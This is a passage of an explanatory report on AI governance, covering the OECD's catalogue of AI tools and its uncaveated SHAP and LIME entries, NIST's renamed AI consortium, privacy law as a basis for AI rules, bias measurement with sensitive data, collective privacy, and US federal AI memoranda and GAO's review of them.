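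Users can also ignore labels. Kaye and Dixon themselves say that plentiful, easy-to-read documentation helped SHAP and LIME spread. More documentation would not have helped unless it described the tools' limits. Kaye and Dixon want developers to display evaluations prominently, and catalogue hosts to require robust documentation before they publish a tool. This should reach more people than a warning in a technical paper, though officials may still not read it.

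Voluntary bodies also cannot compel anyone. A catalogue host can refuse to list a tool, but the developer can still put the code online. The evaluation of AI systems themselves has the same problem. Safety claims still rely entirely on evaluations that companies produce or on assessors that they choose, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026). Voluntary standards can help a developer who wants to do well and give a regulator something tested to adopt, but they are much weaker against a company with something to hide.

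### The OECD catalogue since 2023

In December 2023, Dixon told VentureBeat that "concentrated effort" could bring meaningful improvements within six months. She said the OECD had shown it was willing to work with WPF and that NIST also wanted to do this work.

As of July 2026, the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* accepted submissions from anyone, and its policy was to remove entries that nobody had updated for two years. Software also automatically collected tools from GitHub, a site where developers share code, taking the top 10% by popularity according to one passage and the top 1% according to another. ChatGPT then filled in details such as a tool's purpose and target users, which the OECD said were reviewed later. Popularity is a poor filter, since it was one reason data scientists trusted SHAP-based tools they could not explain.

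It is still unclear how much the OECD checks entries. It tells people submitting a tool that it will vet their entry before publication, but states in its disclosures that it does not independently verify whether information from third parties is accurate, complete or valid. The disclosures are the better guide to how far a listing can be relied on.

In February 2026 the OECD still listed the methods that Kaye and Dixon criticised, with no warnings. Its entry on SHAP called the method "theoretically sound" and included "feature independence" among the desirable properties it satisfies. But independence is an assumption that some SHAP software makes, and when it is false the software can produce the impossible people described earlier. The entry on LIME recommended it especially for "critical fields like healthcare, finance, and legal decision-making". Both entries showed 18,717 citations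 and the same GitHub popularity figures, so at least one set is almost certainly wrong.

The bank in the illustration would get little help from the catalogue either. In December 2025, the OECD's *IBM AI Fairness 360* entry listed finance, healthcare and education alongside personnel management as fields for the toolkit. It did not mention the hiring rule behind the Disparate Impact Remover, and no user had submitted a case study.

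Some of the newest entries show signs of improvement. In October 2026 the OECD listed a Korean record-keeping tool with a note that it was an early-stage product and did not certify compliance. In November the OECD added a security checklist with a note that the organisation whose list it used had not endorsed the tool. The submission form also has a question about the submitter's relation to the tool, which could reveal a conflict of interest. But the form limits the short description to 80 words, which leaves little room for test results or unsuitable uses.

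The Alan Turing Institute's catalogue already does what Kaye and Dixon wanted. Its *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations* entry warns that LIME can give different results on each run, that its simple model may fit a complex one badly, and that users must tune it for each type of data. The OECD could add a similar paragraph to its entry without waiting for a new standard.

### NIST and the AI safety consortium

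In December 2023, NIST asked for comments on its duties under President Biden's executive order on AI. In response, the World Privacy Forum (WPF) requested testing environments for governance tools, standards based on consensus and evidence, and guidelines for evaluating the tools throughout the life of an AI system. It considered the testing environments the most important first step.

In the filing, WPF likewise wanted NIST to test methods for identifying AI-generated content before anyone made them a standard. It knew of no watermark that was reliable on its own. It also warned about software that records who made a photo, where and when, because that information could endanger victims of violence. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

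WPF also belonged to the AI Safety Institute Consortium, through which NIST works with outside organisations on AI research. In March 2025, Dixon signed comments on the planned US AI Action Plan in which the World Privacy Forum (2025) asked the government to fund and staff the consortium fully. It worried that US support was fading, and noted that the US body had been absent from discussions at the Paris AI summit a month earlier, where other countries' institutes were prominent.

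In its comments, WPF also called for research on new governance tools and for a way to test and validate them. Dixon wrote that there was a "dearth" of both good tools and ways to control their quality. This was 15 months after her remark about six months, so by her own account the improvement had not come. She gave the example of makers of AI-enabled medical devices, who often use governance tools to detect problems that could cause malfunctions. A faulty tool could therefore leave a faulty device in use. WPF wanted the government to study these tools and to support voluntary consensus standards for the devices themselves.

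In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to NIST. NIST then renamed the consortium the NIST AI Consortium and widened its scope, according to the American National Standards Institute's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026). The group now also works on AI in scientific research and on promoting US-developed AI. Existing members did not have to reapply, but they had to sign an amendment accepting the new scope, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members*.

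One of the consortium's six task groups is working on a "zero draft" on testing and validating AI, an early text that standards bodies can develop further. This is close to what WPF requested, but it covers AI systems rather than the tools used to govern them. The evaluation platform NIST launched in July 2026 also covers AI systems. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes it as a way to grade models on exclusive data. Under WPF's broad definition, such tests are themselves governance tools, so NIST has been adding to the supply of tools, which WPF also wanted. But officials can't use these additions to find out whether an existing fairness toolkit works.

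### Testing tools in use

Kaye (2025), in *Uncovering Areas for AI Governance Tools Refinement through Real-World Use Case Analysis*, compared how people had put tools from Canada, Chile and Singapore into practice. She looked for shared features and parts that needed work, and identified three areas for further study or improvement: how people apply and interpret the metrics, how they implement the tools, and the users' interests and motives.

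Someone who reads a tool only on paper can easily overlook its users' motives. A Canadian department filling in the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, for example, may be rating a system it already wants to use. Even an honest developer who tested the questionnaire thoroughly might not learn how officials answer it when a high score would mean more work for them.

Kaye concluded that tools need adequate assessment before release, but that some faults may appear only when people use a tool in its real setting. Three countries are too few to show how common such faults are. Her conclusion still shifts the emphasis of the 2023 proposals, because it makes user feedback and repeat testing as important as the checks before release. Users can already submit their experiences to the OECD catalogue, which could collect this evidence.

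## Privacy law as the basis for AI policy in the US and abroad

Even well-tested AI governance tools need rules about who must use them and what happens when an AI system harms someone. Dixon's starting point for these rules is privacy and data protection law, which governments have been revising for about fifty years.

### The argument from history

The Fair Information Practices are short and general. In the OECD's 1980 version, an organisation should limit the personal data it collects, keep the data accurate, state its purpose for collecting them and use them only for that purpose. It should also keep the data secure, be open about its practices, let people see and correct their records, and be accountable for following these rules.

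Kaye and Dixon describe how countries turned these principles into law. The first national laws differed from one another, which obstructed the flow of data across borders, so the EU adopted a common directive in 1995. The directive had shortcomings, and the EU replaced it with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018. By 2023 more than 160 jurisdictions had a data protection law, most of them on the EU pattern. Governments also added privacy regulators, which the Fair Information Practices had not called for, because they soon found that they needed someone to enforce the rules and advise organisations on them.

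Some remedies that were new in the 1970s, such as correcting errors and formally disputing decisions, are now standard, including in credit scoring law. Kaye and Dixon fear that lawmakers will leave these remedies out of AI rules. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, governments hurried to respond, and some proposals departed from "decades of established knowledge and lessons". A law that only required developers to test their models for bias would not help someone who lost a benefit because the system mixed up two people's records. That person needs to see the record, dispute it and get an answer, which privacy law has long provided for in some settings.

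This is a good argument for keeping the remedies, but the history is weaker evidence that they work. The spread of GDPR-style laws shows that governments copied them, and Kaye and Dixon themselves criticised data scientists for trusting SHAP because it was popular. Privacy law also has little bearing on AI that handles no personal data, such as a system that detects cracks in bridges. The World Privacy Forum (WPF) acknowledged in December 2023 that many uses of AI raise no privacy issue.

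### Where the old rules no longer fit

Kaye and Dixon also write that privacy rules as little as ten years old no longer suit some AI systems, and that nobody yet knows what should replace them. For a later report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) asked 12 experts in January 2025 to identify the privacy risks of AI. Several of the risks they identified correspond closely to the old principles.

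| Principle | Problem with AI |
|---|---|
| Limit what you collect | A model can combine scattered data to infer someone's health or finances, which nobody collected |
| Stick to the stated purpose | Developers can train models for other uses on health data that a clinic gathered for patient care |
| Be open | Organisations may use people's data in AI without telling them |
| Let people correct their records | Data can persist in an AI system and be difficult to remove |
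| Protect the data | AI can cross-reference anonymous datasets and work out who is in them |

If nobody knows how privacy law must change, its history cannot show that all of its controls will work on AI. The case for applying privacy law to AI is strongest for its procedures. People can dispute a wrong decision whether a clerk or a neural network made it, provided someone has the authority to reverse it. Rules about the data are harder to apply. Legislators wrote deletion rights with databases in mind, where an administrator can find and erase a record, but a trained model may hold traces of that record across millions of parameters.

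Dixon was looking beyond data protection by 2019. The Privacy Law Scholars Conference's *PLSC 2019* programme lists "From Data Protection to Knowledge Governance", a paper she wrote with the law professor Jane Winn. One session at the 2026 conference was about whether AI law was "just data protection law we kept putting off" or something distinct, a question still open among specialists.

### Measuring bias requires sensitive data

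To find out whether a lender's model refuses more Black applicants than white ones, someone has to know which applicants are Black. Privacy law often restricts collecting this kind of data. Kaye and Dixon call this a paradox, because a company that follows the rule on collecting less data can lose the means to check for discrimination. The makers of fraud scores described earlier were in this position.

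One way round the problem is to guess people's race from their surname and address. But wrong guesses make the groups look more alike than they are. Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants in each of two groups and approves 60% of the first and 40% of the second. If the guess is wrong for a quarter of each group, regardless of who got a loan, the people labelled as the first group will include 750 who belong there and 250 from the second group. The lender will measure approval rates of 55% and 45%. The true ratio is 0.67, which fails the four-fifths rule, but the measured ratio is 0.82, which passes.

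Another approach is to collect the real data and restrict their use. An outside body could hold the data on race, run the comparison and return only the totals. It could also add a little random noise to the totals, a technique called differential privacy, so that nobody can work out one person's entry. The noise hardly matters in a group of 10,000, but in a group of 30 it can hide a real disparity or create a false one. GAO's experts warned that differential privacy involves a trade-off between privacy and useful results.

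Legislators can also write an exception. Kaye and Dixon note that national statistical offices in most countries may analyse sensitive data under their own ethical rules, and that public health bodies often get more freedom in an emergency. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data to detect and correct bias if other data would not suffice. Providers had to limit access to the data and delete it afterwards. Such an exception seems the most practical answer, but it depends on people trusting whoever holds the data. Someone whose government has misused ethnic records has good reason to refuse to provide such data, and Dixon treated attaching ethnicity to a biometric ID as a harm.

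### Privacy for groups

Most privacy laws give individuals the right to consent, see their own file or ask for its deletion. These rights do little when the harm falls on a group. If a health agency sold a small Indigenous community's records with the names removed, an insurer could use the averages to raise prices for everyone who lives there. No one's personal file would have leaked, and even a member who had opted out would pay the higher price.

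Some Indigenous peoples treat data as a community's to govern. Kaye and Dixon point to Te Mana Raraunga, the Māori Data Sovereignty Network, and to principles under which First Nations in Canada decide how others collect, use and share their data. They also cite the 2007 UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which provides for Indigenous peoples to take part in decisions through representatives they choose. One of the few tools in the 2023 survey to deal with Indigenous data comes from New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development, which recommends assessing what a government algorithm means for Māori data.

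Dixon has since written two conference papers on collective privacy. The first, on the Indigenous context, was on the programme at Georgetown University on 31 May 2024, with the law professor Asaf Lubin as commentator. The World Privacy Forum's *WPF paper on collective privacy accepted to Privacy Law Scholar’s Conference* says that only attendees could download it, so its argument is not public. The second was on the programme of the Privacy Law Scholars Conference in May 2026. Its abstract says that AI systems both harm groups and "constitute" them, and that the paper uses case studies to develop a way of governing collective interests.

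Groups that AI creates are harder to protect than existing communities. A Māori tribe has leaders and meetings through which it can refuse a request for data. But an insurer might use a model to group people who work nights, rent their homes and recently changed phones, and charge them all more. These people don't know they belong to a group and have nobody to speak for them, so a regulator or a court would probably have to act on their behalf.

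Collective control can also work against members. A patient may want to share records with researchers when the community's leaders have refused, or a minority may want a bias test that the leaders oppose. A workable law would have to specify who represents the group and when a member can overrule them. In the abstract, Dixon promises a governance structure but gives no details.

### The OECD, the UN and the World Health Organization

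Dixon has pursued much of this agenda through international bodies. The OECD started work on its AI principles in 2018 and appointed a large group of experts, including Dixon, to help governments, industry, trade unions and civil society draft them. The drafters kept the principles as brief as the OECD's privacy guidelines. They cover inclusive growth and well-being, human-centred values and fairness, transparency, robustness and safety, and accountability. Member governments adopted them in May 2019, and the World Privacy Forum also took part in the 2024 update.

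OECD recommendations are not legally binding. Kaye and Dixon describe them as customary international law, on which the International Court of Justice can rule, but this overstates their legal force. A rule becomes customary law only if states generally follow it because they believe the law requires them to. The OECD's AI principles have still had influence. NIST used OECD definitions in its work, and the EU took up the OECD's definition of an AI system for its AI Act. Lawmakers borrowed from the OECD's 1980 privacy guidelines in much the same way. So many people worked on the AI principles that it is impossible to tell from the published text how much Dixon contributed.

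Besides her role in the OECD's AI working party, Dixon has served in other OECD expert groups, including one on AI futures. Her UN work on official statistics is directly relevant to measuring bias, because statistical offices are among the bodies permitted to analyse sensitive data. In 2023, she co-chaired a network of research, academic and technical bodies at the World Health Organization. She now advises the Health Data Collaborative, a partnership that helps countries improve their health data.

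Dixon and Kaye both belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts when they criticised the OECD's tool catalogue in their 2023 report. People who depend on an organisation for access may go easy on it, and the report does treat the OECD gently. Dixon and Kaye call the catalogue's framework a possible model for others and ask the OECD to write the definitive guide for catalogue publishers, which would give the organisation more influence over the field. They disclosed their memberships in their biographies but did not discuss them as a possible conflict of interest, although they wanted tool publishers to declare affiliations that might affect their objectivity.

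Members, however, know how the catalogue works and can press for changes from inside. Kaye and Dixon also named the 15 entries they considered flawed, so anyone can check the criticism without having to trust that the two are independent. Nothing suggests that they held back a finding. But by February 2026 their access had not led to warnings on the SHAP and LIME entries, so its practical value is unproven.

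### Advice to US federal agencies

In the United States, the World Privacy Forum (WPF) took the same approach to the government's own use of AI. The Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that sets management rules for federal agencies, published a draft memorandum on agencies' use of AI in November 2023. WPF replied on 3 December and welcomed the draft, particularly a rule that agencies must stop using an AI system if its risks are unacceptable and they cannot practicably reduce them. It also asked agencies to check the quality of their AI governance tools and to consider dropping fairness measures based on the four-fifths rule.

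Its main proposal was to attach the new AI duties to two existing laws. Under the Privacy Act of 1974, an agency that sets up a system of records on individuals has to publish a notice describing the data, the people covered and how the agency routinely uses the data. The public can comment on the notice. Under the E-Government Act of 2002, an agency has to carry out a privacy impact assessment, a structured review of how a system collects, uses, shares and protects personal data, before it develops or buys technology that handles identifiable information.

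In January 2024, OMB's *Request for Information* (2024) asked how these assessments could deal better with risks that AI makes worse. The World Privacy Forum answered on 29 March with a more detailed version of its plan:

- Each assessment and public notice should state whether the processing involves AI, including AI that a contractor or data vendor uses.
- An agency should revise the assessment before it adds AI to an existing activity.
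- The agency's privacy officer and AI officer should work together where their assessments overlap.
- Assessment should continue for as long as the system is in use.

WPF justified the last point by citing data drift, which occurs when the data a model receives start to differ from the data it was trained on. A hospital might assess a model that reads scans, then buy a new scanner that produces slightly different images. The model may start to miss tumours even though nobody has changed its code, and the earlier assessment would not reveal this.

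WPF was also worried about computer matching, in which agencies compare databases to find, for instance, people who claim a benefit while earning too much to qualify. If AI sets the criteria for a match, the people it picks out may not know that the criteria were biased or inadequate. WPF wanted agencies to disclose and vet any AI used for matching. It also wanted them to name commercial sources such as credit bureaus, using wording from a 2021 report by Robert Gellman that WPF had sponsored. OMB could do most of this by changing its guidance, without waiting for Congress.

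The proposal would take little effort and would create a public record in a familiar place. But WPF called the requirements for impact assessments decades out of date, and said that most Privacy Act notices get little or no public response. It found 487 documents mentioning the Act in a year of the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and did not have enough staff to review them all. Hardly anyone reads these notices, so adding a line about AI would inform journalists and specialist groups more than the people the records describe. WPF also sees a benefit inside the agency, because officials have to think through a system to describe it.

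OMB issued the final memorandum, M-24-10, on 28 March 2024. In *Initial Analysis of the new U.S. governance for Federal Agency use*, published the same day, Dixon (2024) described extensive requirements, including those for buying AI systems, assessing their risks and informing the public. In a summary on its *AI Governance* page, the World Privacy Forum highlights the guidance on biometrics as a significant change in federal policy and predicts that the minimum practices for AI affecting people's safety or rights will become a reference point for regulators in the US and elsewhere.

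### The 2025 replacement and GAO's review

The memorandum lasted about a year. President Trump ordered a revision in January 2025, and on 3 April OMB replaced it with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. A companion memorandum, M-25-22, covers buying AI. The new policy puts more weight on adopting AI quickly, but agencies must still assess "high-impact" uses, including their effects on privacy and civil rights, and must involve their senior privacy officials early when they buy AI that handles personal data. Friedler (2026) traces the protections in the OMB memoranda to earlier work on civil rights harms from AI, so privacy law is only one of the traditions that federal AI rules can build on.

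GAO then examined how well OMB's guidance dealt with privacy. Its experts had identified 13 challenges, and GAO judged that OMB could reasonably address ten of them. By January 2026 the guidance fully addressed two, on staff skills and on using AI with privacy protections on a large scale, and partly addressed the other eight. It did not specify the privacy risks agencies should consider when updating their policies or explain how to cover AI in a privacy impact assessment. GAO recommended that OMB fill these gaps through new guidance or by sharing information among agencies. OMB did not comment.

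The finding on impact assessments supports WPF, which had asked for such instructions two years earlier. GAO's experts also suggested repeating assessments as new risks appear. Dixon was not on the panel, so the support is mostly independent, although one of the 12 experts, Rumman Chowdhury of the non-profit Humane Intelligence, was also a source for Kaye and Dixon's 2023 report.

The experts were less confident than WPF about the Privacy Act. They warned that its exemption for "routine use" could let agencies feed personal data into AI more widely than intended, since agencies largely decide what counts as routine. They wanted Congress to pass a comprehensive privacy law that deals explicitly with AI. WPF's administrative changes would make the use of AI more visible in the meantime but would not close that exemption.

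GAO based its ratings on comparing documents with a list of challenges, much as Kaye and Dixon read governance tools without running them, so a challenge rated "fully addressed" may persist in practice. For example, the memorandum encourages agencies to recruit AI specialists, but they may still fail to hire any. GAO did not rate the 2024 memorandum, so its review cannot show whether privacy protection improved or worsened when the policy changed.

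### State laws and federal preemption

Dixon's position on state AI laws is hard to establish. The World Privacy Forum's list of its AI work, which runs to its March 2025 comments on the AI Action Plan, includes no filing on Colorado's or California's AI laws or on whether federal law should override them. The closest item is a question-and-answer session on privacy and AI that Dixon was due to hold with Washington State's privacy office on 30 January 2025. The list may not cover everything she has said.

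The dispute over preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, grew out of a 2025 budget bill. The House version included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, intended to give Congress time to pass its own comprehensive law, according to *United States* (2026). The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a national standard. Supporters of a single rule argue that AI services cross state lines and that complying with up to 50 different laws is especially hard for small companies. Supporters of state laws reply that Congress had still not passed a general AI law by early 2026, so blocking the states would leave people with fewer protections, and that states can try out rules before the whole country adopts them. The history of privacy law gives each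 side some support, since conflicting national laws obstructed data flows but also taught governments what a common law needed. The effect of a federal AI law would depend largely on whether it set a minimum that states could exceed, as Congress did for medical privacy, or a maximum.
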